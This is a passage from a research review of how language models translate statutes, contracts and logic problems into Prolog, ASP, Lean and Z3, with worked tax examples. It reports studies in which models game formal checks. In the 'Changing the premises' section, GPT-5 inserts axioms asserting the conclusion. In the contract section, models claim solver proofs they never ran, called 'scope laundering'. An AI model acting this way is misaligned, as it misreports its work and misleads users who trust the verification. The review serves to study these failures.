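Kordjamshidi and colleagues summarize the tax study by Jurayj and colleagues in a way that makes reference rules look much less useful than they were. Their summary lists 50 correct answers for GPT-5, 38 for GPT-4.1 and 9 for DeepSeek-V3 with "ground-truth rules". In the original tables, those numbers belong to a stricter procedure, which accepts an answer only if a whole-program run and a facts-only run agree. The facts-only scores are 86, 87 and 78. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude from their summary that the earlier Prolog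 system gave no more correct answers than direct answering. With the facts-only scores, four of the five models in their summary gave more correct answers using Prolog than answering directly, and DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer.

### Do exemplars hurt reasoning models?

Jurayj and colleagues conclude that, with exemplars and reference rules, chat models are consistently better than reasoning models at translating facts, but their table supports a narrower claim. The two large gaps both involve DeepSeek-R1, either directly or through a Llama model trained on its reasoning. GPT-4.1 solved six more cases than o3, a difference that could be due to chance, and GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4.1. In the Qwen pair, the reasoning model solved five more cases than the chat model.

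Those two models also failed in different ways, so a single explanation may not cover both. R1 gave no usable answer in 44 cases. If its programs had run as often as DeepSeek-V3's, with the same execution accuracy, it would have solved about 69 cases instead of 40. The R1-trained Llama model usually produced a program that ran, but two thirds of its answers were wrong.

The DeepSeek pair is the cleanest comparison because both models come from the same base. R1's training relied heavily on reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Jurayj and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to carry out the kind of reasoning steps that Prolog would execute, whereas the task here is to copy a pattern of translation. If so, long reasoning would help with calculating a tax bill or choosing provisions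 but hinder this simpler task. They did not test the idea, for example by limiting R1's reasoning or examining what it wrote in its failed programs.

The distance between the exemplars and the answer is another possible explanation. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) proposes that reasoning text weakens what a model learns from exemplars by separating them from the answer. In one experiment, the researchers took reasoning the model had already written, placed it before the exemplars, and asked for an immediate answer. Performance improved substantially. R1 writes a long chain of thought between the exemplars and its program, so it may follow the names and conventions less closely when it writes the facts. This explanation is also untested for Prolog.

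Exemplars have clearly hurt reasoning models in mathematics. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five fairly small models, two of them trained on R1's reasoning. For each question, they gave the model the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with detailed solutions. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three exemplars lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. DeepSeek leaves exemplars out when it evaluates its reasoning models, out of concern that they lower performance.

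In one of the failures, the model copied the rule from a similar exemplar. The question asked for a selection from a row of chairs in which no chosen chair had both of its neighbours chosen as well. The exemplar banned adjacent pairs, and the model applied that stricter ban to the question. It could have learned from the exemplar to list which chairs were next to each other, and then applied the new condition. A similar error could occur with a tax exemplar whose deduction has slightly different conditions.

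To prevent copying, Wang and colleagues had models compare the exemplar with the new problem, extract a general strategy, and then reason about the new problem without the exemplar's solution in view. With this method, GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME, up from 34% without exemplars. So an exemplar can contain useful information even when a model that imitates it lowers its score.

Copying is less risky, however, when the model translates only the facts, because it is supposed to reproduce the exemplar's names and structure. O3's results fit this: with exemplars, it did much worse on the hard tax cases in *DeonticBench*, where the exemplars included rules to imitate, but slightly better in the facts-only experiment. The two experiments used different cases and exemplars, so the contrast is only suggestive.

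R1 can learn well from exemplars on other tasks. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five sentiment levels rose from 76.77% with no exemplars to 91.29% with thirty. The boundary between neighbouring levels is partly a convention, and labelled reviews show where it lies. So a general inability to use exemplars can't explain R1's poor tax results.

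Reasoning models also did no worse overall in the study by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, which gave models written instructions instead of similar cases. On numeric cases through Prolog, the reasoning models o4-mini and o1 scored 85.4% and 79.2%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored 81.3% and 82.3%. This result would be expected if retrieved cases confused the reasoning models in the earlier study, but also if the problem were peculiar to R1, which Kordjamshidi and colleagues did not test as a translator.

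### Who writes the rules

The facts-only results depend on hand-made translations of SARA's statutes and cases. The retrieval method needs both, because each new case requires a stock of similar cases with checked translations. Written instructions need the rules and a careful description of the vocabulary. That description should take less work to prepare than dozens of worked cases, but its writer must know the encoding well enough to explain, for instance, why a house is labelled a "patient".

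Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that it is restrictive to assume that people have translated the statutes into code by hand. Their cost estimates include penalties for wrong returns and the price of sending unanswered cases to a professional, but not the labour of encoding the law. They point out that one project has already encoded the French tax code and another Canadian policy proposals, and that American companies build similar logic into their tax software.

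Preparing the rules in advance can make each later case cheaper and faster. When given the rules, GPT-4.1, a chat model, matched GPT-5, a reasoning model, and chat models answer much faster. A taxpayer could correct a detail and see the new result without a long wait. However, someone must update the code and check it again after each amendment.

How often the rules can be reused depends on the field. Every SARA case relies on the same nine sections, and every airline case on the same policy, so each group needs only one encoding. The housing questions in *DeonticBench* involve statutes from different states, and the immigration appeals also cite different authorities. *DeonticBench* considered translating each statute once and storing it in a library, but generates the rules afresh for each question to avoid maintaining a library as the law changes across years and states.

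## Programs that run and give the wrong answer

A Prolog engine reports an error if a bracket is missing, if a rule calls an undefined predicate, or if the program tries to subtract a word from a number. But it doesn't compare the program with the statute or the description of the case, so it uses a misstated rule or fact as if it were correct.

Ann's program should return $4,600. Each change in the table makes the answer wrong, but the program still runs.

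| Change to the program | Dependants counted | Taxable income | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara's age is 17 instead of 20 | Ben and Cara | $26,000 | $4,200 |
| Both ages are missing | None | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| All income is taxed at 20% | Ben | $28,000 | $5,600 |
| The `dependant` rule has no age limit | Ben and Cara | $26,000 | $4,200 |

The program with no `age` facts normally stops with an error in SWI-Prolog, the version of Prolog that *DeonticBench* uses. Adding the line `:- dynamic age/2.` prevents the error by declaring that these facts may be absent. The engine then fails to prove that either child is under 19, so the program denies Ann her deduction.

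The program with the wrong age and the program without an age limit both return $4,200. The first applies the law correctly to one wrong fact, so its rules would work for another family. The second has all the facts right but would count a child of 40 as a dependant. A reader can't tell from the answer which error occurred. A safeguard that has the model write several programs and checks whether their answers agree would accept this pair.

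A wrong program can also return the right answer. For a family whose children are 8 and 12, the program without an age limit calculates the tax correctly. Errors can also cancel out in Ann's own case. If the model records Cara's age as 17 and leaves out Ben's, the program counts Cara as the one dependant instead of Ben and still returns the correct tax of $4,600. Execution accuracy counts right answers, so it can overstate how many programs are correct.

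A reference program can have the same problem. In the immigration bond appeal from *DeonticBench*, the published Prolog rules count the failure to produce the foreign national as a substantial violation only if the program can prove that the defective hearing notice is no defence. It can prove this only if the person has raised the notice as a defence, so someone who offered no excuse would not have committed a substantial violation. The program still correctly dismisses the appeal, because a successful appeal also requires substantial performance of the bond, and nobody produced the foreign national. Experts checked only a sample of the reference programs, so they could easily have missed an error like this.

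To catch such errors automatically, software would have to compare the meaning of the program with the meaning of the text. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal language.

### Errors in the hardest cases

*DeonticBench* compared models' programs with the reference programs and sorted the errors into four types. In a wrong-rule error, the model applied the wrong statute, subsection or fee schedule. In a wrong-fact error, it chose the right rule but misstated the case, for example by giving someone the wrong filing status. In a numerical error, the rule and the facts were right but a formula or threshold was wrong. Programming bugs were low-level Prolog mistakes unrelated to the reasoning.

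The table shows the percentage of errors of each type. It covers only hard cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt.

| | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Numerical | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts, no exemplars | 35 | 52 | 13 | – |
| Tax amounts, exemplars | 31 | 42 | 22 | 6 |
| Tax yes/no, no exemplars | 47 | 42 | 12 | – |
| Tax yes/no, exemplars | 55 | 45 | – | – |
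| Airline, no exemplars | 12 | 6 | 75 | 7 |
| Airline, exemplars | – | – | 100 | – |
| Immigration, no exemplars | 77.3 | – | – | 22.7 |
| Immigration, exemplars | 42.6 | 11.5 | – | 42.3 |
| Housing, no exemplars | 93.5 | – | – | 6.5 |
| Housing, exemplars | 96.8 | – | – | 3.2 |

(The immigration figures with exemplars add up to only 96.4. The 42.6 may be a misprint for 46.2, which would bring the total to 100.)

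The share of wrong rules is high in housing law partly because the questions contain almost no case facts and require no calculation, which leaves little else for a model to get wrong.

Tax cases contain many more facts, and a small error in one can change which rules apply. In the case of Alice, the widow with six farm workers, the program must state that she had not remarried in 2017. If the model writes 2016 instead, the engine finds no fact that matches the rule for surviving spouses. It moves on to another filing status without warning, and the program may use the wrong tax rates.

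Prolog does the arithmetic when a model writes a program, so the numerical errors must lie in what the model wrote for Prolog to calculate, such as the formula for phasing out a deduction or the choice of free bags. *DeonticBench* instead concludes from these errors that arithmetic precision limits models in quantitative fields, which is a strange explanation for programs. The 100% for airline cases with exemplars also rests on very few cases. O3 solved 90.8% of the 80 hard airline cases with exemplars, so there can be at most seven that all three models got wrong every time.

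Looking only at cases that failed on every attempt leaves out occasional mistakes. Each model tried each tax and immigration case four times, making twelve attempts per case. If a bug had an independent 50% chance of spoiling each attempt, all twelve would fail in only one case in 4,096. The table therefore mainly shows errors that models repeat, such as misreading a provision the same way each time. It gives little information about how often a program crashes or gets a fact wrong on an ordinary case.

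### Exceptions to exceptions

Statutes often state a general rule, limit it with an exception, and then limit the exception. Suppose that Ann's tax code also counts a full-time student of any age as a dependant, unless the student earns more than $5,000. Cara is a full-time student who earns $8,000, so Ann still owes $4,600. The rules for dependants become:

```
dependant(P, C) :- child(P, C), age(C, A), A < 19.
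dependant(P, C) :- child(P, C), student(C), \+ high_earner(C).

high_earner(C) :- earnings(C, E), E > 5000.
```

The symbol `\+` means the engine cannot prove what follows. If the model leaves out the condition about high earners, Cara counts as a dependant and the program returns $4,200. If it leaves out the whole rule about students, the program returns the correct $4,600 but would deny the deduction to a parent whose student child earns nothing.

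A missing fact can now lower the tax as well as raise it. If the program omits Ben's age, Ann loses a deduction. But if it lists Ben's earnings and omits Cara's, the engine can't prove that Cara is a high earner, so Ann gets a deduction she isn't entitled to.

The program can give the wrong answer even when it states the law correctly. If Ben, who is 17, is also a student with low earnings, he qualifies as a dependant under both rules. Ann's program counts the names collected by `findall`, which lists a person once for each way of proving that they are a dependant. This worked when there was only one rule, but with two, Ben is counted twice and the tax comes to $4,200 again.

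Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, call applying a general rule but dropping an exception to it "silent scope omission". Their benchmark, NormBench, tests whether models can work out which clause limits which. Its 2,290 items are mostly Chinese laws and local policies, with some official English translations. A smaller set comes from US tax law, European data protection law and company policies. For each provision, the model builds a tree that links every exception to the rule it limits, and identifies the exact words for each part.

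The main score for these links runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on provisions with no exceptions, 0.18 on those with one level of exceptions, and 0.07 on those whose exceptions had exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.24 to 0.13 over the same range, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.24 to 0.10. Chen and colleagues report that nesting still lowered scores when they compared provisions of similar length. The models were much better at finding relevant text than at connecting it. The source supported 79% of the passages that GPT-5.2 marked, but the model often attached them to the wrong rule.

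The scores are low even without exceptions, partly because the test is strict. Legally trained annotators working separately produced the same arrangement of exceptions only 65.9% of the time before they discussed their differences. A language model drafted the trees for them to check, and only 80 of 200 audited drafts needed no structural changes. Among drafts with nested exceptions, 25% needed none.

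Models also built different trees from the same provision when its language changed. Chen and colleagues gave them 500 provisions in Chinese and in official English translation. Claude's trees were about equally good in both languages, but the score for how well its Chinese and English trees matched averaged only 0.38. GPT-5.2's score averaged 0.30. A program built from the Chinese text might therefore grant an exception that a program built from the English text denies.

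NormBench doesn't run programs on cases, so these scores don't show how often a misplaced exception changes an answer. An exception matters only when the facts trigger it. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a tree of the statute to prompts for questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by half a percentage point on questions whose statutes contained exceptions, but by 6 points on those where another model judged that an exception was active. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the tree on both sets, though its loss was smaller on the second.

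Models can write exceptions well when the task makes the exceptions clear. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had models use answer set programming, a relative of Prolog in which a rule can hold by default unless an exception applies. In one set of problems, models had to decide whether a conclusion holds in every state of affairs that a set of default rules allows. Five models averaged 59.0% when answering directly and 90.5% with programs, which they could revise after seeing the solver's output. On another set, BoardgameQA, where the input specifies which of two conflicting rules takes priority, programs brought no overall gain (82.4%, compared with 84.7% for direct answers). These problems test default reasoning, not real statutes. The difficulty in NormBench may therefore lie less in writing an exception as code than in working out from legal prose which rule it limits.

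### Assumptions that the text leaves out

A translator also has to decide how to handle facts that the description doesn't mention. For Alice the widow, the reference program includes the fact that she had not remarried. In another tax case in *DeonticBench*, the question is whether a provision about dependants applies to Alice's son Bob, and the program's rule excludes a child who files a joint return with a spouse. The description doesn't mention a joint return, so the reference program adds no fact and relies on the engine to treat a joint return as false. Either approach works if the rule is written to match. But if a rule requires the fact `not_remarried` and the model leaves it out because the description doesn't mention a remarriage, the engine can't establish that Alice is a surviving spouse.

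Contracts depend on even more unstated assumptions. For their study of confidentiality agreements, Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from ContractNLI, a collection based on 607 real agreements. Each example pairs a premise P from a contract with a hypothesis H. Under the new definition, P entails H only if P and "not H" cannot both be true, and it contradicts H only if P and H cannot both be true. Every other pair is neutral. The researchers changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral, including 71 that had been entailments.

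One premise applies a duty of confidentiality to everything a party discloses, whatever the "way or form". The hypothesis is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. The strict label is neutral because the inference assumes that speaking is one of those ways or forms, though most readers would accept the hypothesis. The researchers also wrote versions of such hypotheses that needed no extra assumption, bringing the set to 610 examples. Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81.0% of the labels. They disagreed mostly about whether a premise fully or almost fully supported a hypothesis.

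The models were instructed to write any necessary assumptions as explicit formulas, and they sometimes wrote too many. In one example, the premise was only that either party must return all materials on request within a certain number of days. The hypothesis was that the recipient could keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying it. The model added formulas for permissions and obligations that supposedly survived the agreement, none of which appeared in the premise. Z3 cannot distinguish invented assumptions like these from reasonable ones, because it receives both as formulas.

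When DeepSeek-V3.2 classified the examples directly, it labeled neutral pairs as entailments in 12.1% of all cases and entailments as neutral in 9.8%. When Z3 checked the model's formulas instead, the first error fell to 1.1% and the second rose to 21.5%. A lawyer using the solver to find obligations in a contract would see fewer false ones but miss more real ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's published accuracy scores don't match its published error counts. It scored 83.0% when it judged its own formulas and 74.5% when Z3 judged them, which seems to show that the model fills in assumptions missing from the formulas. But the misclassifications with Z3 add up to only 12.0% of cases, and the paper reports no invalid programs, which implies an accuracy of 88%. The misclassifications in Claude's own judgments add up to 19.8%, which implies an accuracy of about 80%. If the detailed counts are right, Z3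 judged Claude's formulas more accurately than Claude did.

For some other models, much of the gap came from programs that didn't work. DeepSeek produced no valid program in 23.6% of cases, even after three rounds of correction. Z3 was right in 45.3% of all cases but 59% of those with a valid program, which is much closer to the 64.2% the model scored on its own. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the same adjustment reduces a five-point gap to about one point. Qwen2.5-72B still did 12 points better than Z3, so it may have been using assumptions that its formulas left out.

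A model that does this can make its answer look more rigorous than it is. It reports an entailment or a contradiction as if a solver had found it, although it hasn't run the code and Z3 returns "neutral" when the code is run. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid inputs are excluded. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, because the models were prompted to classify each example by running the solver. Some of these answers were probably correct, but a lawyer who relied on them would be wrong to believe that a solver had proved them.

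### Changing the premises to get a proof

A model that writes the premises as well as the proof can make a proof succeed by changing the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, investigated how often this happens. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to solve 303 logic problems (203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval) in the proof-checking language Lean. A Lean proof can state premises as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from them. Each model attempted every problem three times in each condition and could revise code that failed to compile.

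In the single-pass conditions, the model wrote the axioms and the proof together. In the basic version, it could answer true, false or uncertain. In another, the researchers told it which answer to prove, once for true and once for false, and allowed it to report failure. In a third, they added pressure by hinting that a literal translation might not be enough and removing the example of a model reporting failure.

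In the basic version, 94% to 98% of the models' definite answers were correct. When a hint told them to prove the wrong answer, they usually reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 124 wrong answers from the three versions and found the translation faithful in 95 of them. With the hint, 17 of 49 wrong answers had unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other versions. Of these 29 translations, only two stated the conclusion as an axiom, while 11 added common knowledge that the premises didn't contain.

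If the axioms match the premises and Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows. So for each of the 95 translations judged faithful, either the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, the judge missed an error, or the model's stated answer didn't match its proof. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises, from which Lean can prove anything, and one with a wrong label.

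Splitting the work into two stages produced more invented axioms. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove. It was then given these with the original problem and told to add a proof without changing anything. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In the 105 of these that the researchers analysed, the additions stated the conclusion itself in 59 runs, added common knowledge in 17, were simply invented in 13 and created a contradiction in 12. The additions tended to follow failed attempts at a proof. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, it averaged 2.06 attempts when it did and 1.31 when it didn't.

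DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors came mainly from the first stage, as in a problem about the Olympics. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Games. A proof needs a rule connecting medals won in a city with medals won at the Games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, although it still answered "uncertain". R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. R1 acknowledged in its written reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and R1's answer, "true", matched the answer key.

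Software can detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. That comparison can't detect R1's mistranslation, because the axioms never changed, and the judge missed it too. The researchers manually checked 50 of the judge's decisions and found six errors it had missed. They also examined only a sample of the correct answers. The results therefore show that detected cheating was rare in single-pass generation, but some may have gone undetected. The two-stage design may also have encouraged invention, since a model couldn't go back and revise a bad translation.

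In a Prolog tax program, a model could state the conclusion as an axiom with a line such as `tax(ann, 4600).` The model would have worked out the tax in text, and the Prolog engine would only repeat it. The *DeonticBench* prompt for housing law tells models to derive the result from the statute rather than write it in directly. Reference rules make this shortcut harder because the model can't alter the law, but the model can still assert a legal conclusion as if it were a fact of the case.

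Newer models also change what they translate, sometimes improving it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof using the right factors, so Lean's approval did not show whether the user's argument was valid.

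Similar differences appear between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code, which prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The theorem stands, because Lean has checked a proof of it. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that Lean hasn't checked every argument in the paper, though they don't claim that the unchecked arguments are wrong. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a careful reader from checking the translation of a single statute.

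A tax program has to follow the law as enacted, including its drafting mistakes, whereas a mathematical proof can take any valid route to the theorem. Suppose the drafters of Ann's code had accidentally applied the 20% rate only to taxable income above $12,000, leaving the $2,000 between the two bands untaxed. A model that closed the gap by taxing that $2,000 at 20% would overcharge Ann by $400, and the program would still run without an error.

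## How the choice of formal language changes the result

In the main experiments on tax cases, models wrote programs in Prolog, but they could also have used answer set programming, first-order logic, constraints for Z3 or ordinary Python. The choice of language affects how often a program runs and how often it gives the right answer. It can also change the answer when the case leaves out a fact.

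### One rule and one missing fact

Suppose that Ann's tax code counts a child under 19 as a dependant unless the child is married. Ben is 17, and nothing in the case mentions a marriage. In answer set programming (ASP), the rule is:

```
dependant(C) :- child(C), under19(C), not married(C).
```

Here `not` means that the program cannot derive that C is married, so Ben counts as a dependant. Prolog handles the rule the same way, with `\+` in place of `not`. *Not What You Meant* (2026), which tests whether models follow a specified reading of negation, includes a prompt with instructions to translate "P unless Q" in this form.

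In first-order logic, the rule might be:

```
∀x (dependant(x) ↔ child(x) ∧ under19(x) ∧ ¬married(x))
```

The condition `¬married(x)` holds only if someone has stated or proved that x is not married. A theorem prover such as Prover9 therefore can't prove or disprove that Ben is a dependant, so the answer is "uncertain". To get the ASP answer, the model has to add the fact that Ben is unmarried.

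Z3 can take the same formula, but it looks for values that satisfy all the constraints together. The constraints can be satisfied whether or not Ben is married, so if the program only requires a tax amount that fits them, Z3 may return either $4,600 or $5,000. In Python, the result depends on how the model writes the lookup. `child.get("married", False)` treats a missing entry as "not married", while `child["married"]` stops with an error.

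ASP also has a second, stricter negation. A rule containing `-married(C)` applies only if the program states or can derive that C is unmarried, as in first-order logic. An ASP solver also computes sets of conclusions that fit the rules, called answer sets, while Prolog searches for a proof of one query. Given the rules "A unless B" and "B unless A", Prolog loops forever, but an ASP solver returns two answer sets, one with A and one with B.

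A model answering in text has no built-in convention for missing facts, so the prompt has to supply one. *ClosureBench* (2026) keeps the facts of each case fixed and changes only the stated convention. A system that always read a missing fact the same way would score 70% overall while failing every case in which the convention changes the answer. Models usually did well when the prompt declared all the records complete. Several did worse when it declared only some complete, answering "unknown" when the correct answer was "false". Kowalski's proposal for legislation requires this distinction, because it applies the closed-world assumption only where someone has declared a list complete.

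Ishay and Lee measured how much the choice of formal language matters for handling exceptions. They gave five models the same problems and the same chances to revise their code. The models wrote ASP in one condition and constraints for an SMT solver such as Z3 in the other. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| | ASP | SMT |
|---|---|---|
| Default rules: true in every answer set? | 92.9 | 35.8 |
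| Default rules: true in at least one? | 84.3 | 35.0 |
| Conflicting rules with priorities (BoardgameQA) | 82.1 | 60.1 |
| Large grid puzzles | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| Custom grid puzzles, up to 12 × 12 | 56.2 | 72.2 |
| Sudoku variants | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Planning | 53.2 | 60.6 |

On the first set, the SMT programs led to the answer "unknown" in 94.5% of cases, although that was the correct answer in only a third of cases. The same thing happens in the example of Ben when no one states that he is unmarried. A model can avoid this by writing out the missing facts and priorities itself, and o4-mini did score 80% on BoardgameQA with SMT. The other four models scored between 49.5% and 64%.

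ASP's lower scores on puzzles and planning seem to come partly from the models' unfamiliarity with the language. A guide to common ASP constructs, about 2,600 tokens long, raised average accuracy on those four sets from 61.4% to 73.1%. SMT scored 69.2% without a guide, and might also have improved with one. A guide to ASP more than eight times as long raised its accuracy only to 70.0%.

### Programs that run in one language and fail in another

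Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, had already found large differences between solvers. They gave four models one example each and had them translate problems from ProofWriter, ProntoQA and FOLIO for Z3, Prover9 and Pyke, a Python tool for simple if-then rules. They did not allow repairs or guesses. In the table, "ran" is the execution rate, and "right" is the execution accuracy calculated from their combined results.

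| | Z3 ran | Z3 right | Prover9 ran | Prover9 right | Pyke ran | Pyke right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 99% | 94% | 98% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 98% | 88% | 92% | 66% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 88% | 98% | 85% | 75% | 54% | 83% |
| Command R+ | 83% | 97% | 59% | 89% | 61% | 87% |

Lam and colleagues describe the variation in execution rates as nearly 50%. In these combined results, the highest and lowest rates both come from Pyke, one with GPT-4o and the other with Gemini, so the choice of model matters as much as the choice of solver. For a single model, the largest gap between solvers is 34 points. The Pyke figures also exclude FOLIO, the hardest of the three sets, because Pyke cannot express "either A or B but not both".

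A high execution rate didn't guarantee high execution accuracy. Nearly all of GPT-4o's Pyke programs ran, but one in seven gave the wrong answer. Only three quarters of its Z3 programs ran, but almost all of those were right. Some failures had trivial causes. When the researchers reran an earlier Z3 experiment with GPT-3.5, the execution rate fell from 99% to 20% because the model now left out a closing bracket.

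In *Making LLMs Reason?* (February 2025), Beiser and Penz compared Pyke with ASP using only GPT-4o-mini. On ProofWriter, with an example that simply translated the text, 82.2% of the ASP programs ran, compared with 65.2% of the Pyke programs. Their results therefore only weakly support their conclusion that the choice of language left the execution rate relatively unaffected.

The style of the example mattered even more than the language. One version replaced meaningful names such as `wumpus` with `p1` and `p2`, and another kept the names and added comments quoting the original sentences. On ProntoQA, ASP's accuracy was 42.4% with the first version and 95.6% with the second. Pyke and ASP never differed by more than 13 points when the style of example was the same. With the meaningless names, the programs that ran were right about half the time in both languages, no better than chance.

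By September, Beiser and colleagues had extended the comparison to seven models, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with eight styles of example. They tested Pyke, ASP and two notations for first-order logic: the usual mathematical symbols, and the format of NLTK, a Python library. They used the same prover, Prover9, for both notations. Accuracy, averaged over the models, the styles and two datasets (ProntoQA and ProofWriter), was 45.8% for Pyke, 53.9% for ASP, 60.4% for NLTK and 65.3% for the mathematical notation. They tested only the two logic notations on FOLIO, because its problems are close to impossible to express in standard logic programming.

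This time the execution rate clearly varied with the language. ASP programs ran relatively often, but NLTK's advantage came more from the accuracy of the programs that ran. Programs in the mathematical notation ran more often than NLTK programs, with similar execution accuracy. Since the logic and the prover were the same, that advantage must come from how models write the notation. But the five-point gap in overall accuracy is small relative to the spread of the results.

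The typical mistakes differed by language. Models left out line breaks in Pyke and combined ASP's two negations into `-not`, which is invalid. In first-order logic they misplaced brackets or gave the same predicate one argument in one place and two in another.

The September study confirmed that Pyke is a poor default choice, but it also cast doubt on any general ranking of languages. Llama-8B averaged 6.8% with ASP and 54.9% with NLTK, while DeepSeek-R1 did best with ASP, at 88.8%. R1's results also depended heavily on the token limit. Its average for the mathematical notation was 21.1% with a limit of 2,048 tokens for reasoning and program together, and 85.5% with ten times that limit. A researcher who tested only the lower limit could easily have blamed the language when R1 had run out of tokens before finishing its programs.

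### Forcing the syntax to be valid

If many programs fail because of misplaced brackets, constrained decoding can prevent these errors. A grammar determines which tokens may come next, and the software sets the probability of all others to zero. After an equals sign, for example, the grammar might allow only `True` or `False`.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that ruling out invalid outputs generally improves answers, because their probability moves to valid ones. But some of it moves to valid outputs that are wrong. Suppose the model is about to write Ben's age and gives `17`, the right age, a probability of 60%, and `20` and invalid text 20% each. Once the software rules out the invalid text, the probability of `17` rises to 75% and that of `20` to 25%. The program now always runs, but its execution accuracy, which counts only programs that run, is still 75%.

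*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) tested the effect of forcing models to write valid ASP. It used small, old models on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require general knowledge. The model first wrote down premises and then translated them into ASP. The constraint lowered the share of questions without an answer from 17.8% to 1.5%, but accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 54.5%, still below the 60.6% for chain of thought. If the other answers stayed the same, the newly answered questions were right about 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The constrained system also used a different model for the translation, so the constraint may not explain the whole change. Chen attributes most of the remaining errors to meaning. For example, one premise may give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", so the solver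 can't compare them.

An older experiment, in *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023), shows the same thing more directly. A grammar guaranteed that every formula from the open models was well formed, so all their errors were in meaning. In a sample of ten wrong formulas for one type of ambiguous sentence, nine lacked a predicate.

In another approach, the model fills in a formula's structure piece by piece, and software assembles the text. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports that up to 99% of formulas produced this way were syntactically correct, more than with constrained decoding. The gain was largest for small models. The 99% figure measures only syntax, so a formula that leaves out an exception would still count as correct.

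### Choosing a language for each problem

If no language is best for every problem, a system could choose one after reading the problem. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose between first-order logic, logic programming in Pyke and constraints for Z3. On 300 problems from three datasets, this scored 96.0%, compared with 79.7% for first-order logic alone, 78.7% for Z3, 69.3% for Pyke and 70.7% for a random choice. The gain over the best single language, first-order logic, was therefore about 16 points. The abstract gives this gain as 25%, which is actually the gap to random choice.

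Most of the gain from letting GPT-4 choose the language comes from recognizing the ordering puzzles in LogicalDeduction. On these, Z3 scored 90.0% and first-order logic 42.0%. Only 32% of the first-order programs ran, and about 14 points of the 42.0% seem to come from random guesses for programs that failed. On ProofWriter, first-order logic did better, scoring 95.5% against 63.8% for Z3. Using Z3 for LogicalDeduction and first-order logic for the other two datasets would have averaged 94.8%, about one point less than GPT-4's choices on the same full datasets.

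Choosing a formal language is also much easier for models than writing in it. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) had models send each problem to one of four solvers: Pyke, Prover9, Z3 or MiniZinc, which handles constraint puzzles. The table shows how often the models chose the solver that the researchers had assigned to the dataset, and how often the final answer was right.

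| | Expected solver | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7% | 12.6% |

Solvers other than the expected one sometimes work well too. Xu and colleagues assigned ProofWriter to Pyke and got 94.7% with GPT-4o, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment, Pyke scored 78.8% on the same dataset, well behind first-order logic.

*SymbolLKG* (2026) uses Z3 for problems with many constraints or arithmetic, and Prover9 for problems with logical rules but no numbers. Tax cases would be harder to assign. Ann's case has both rules and numbers, and neither solver assumes that Ben is unmarried.

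### When the comparison with text depends on the language

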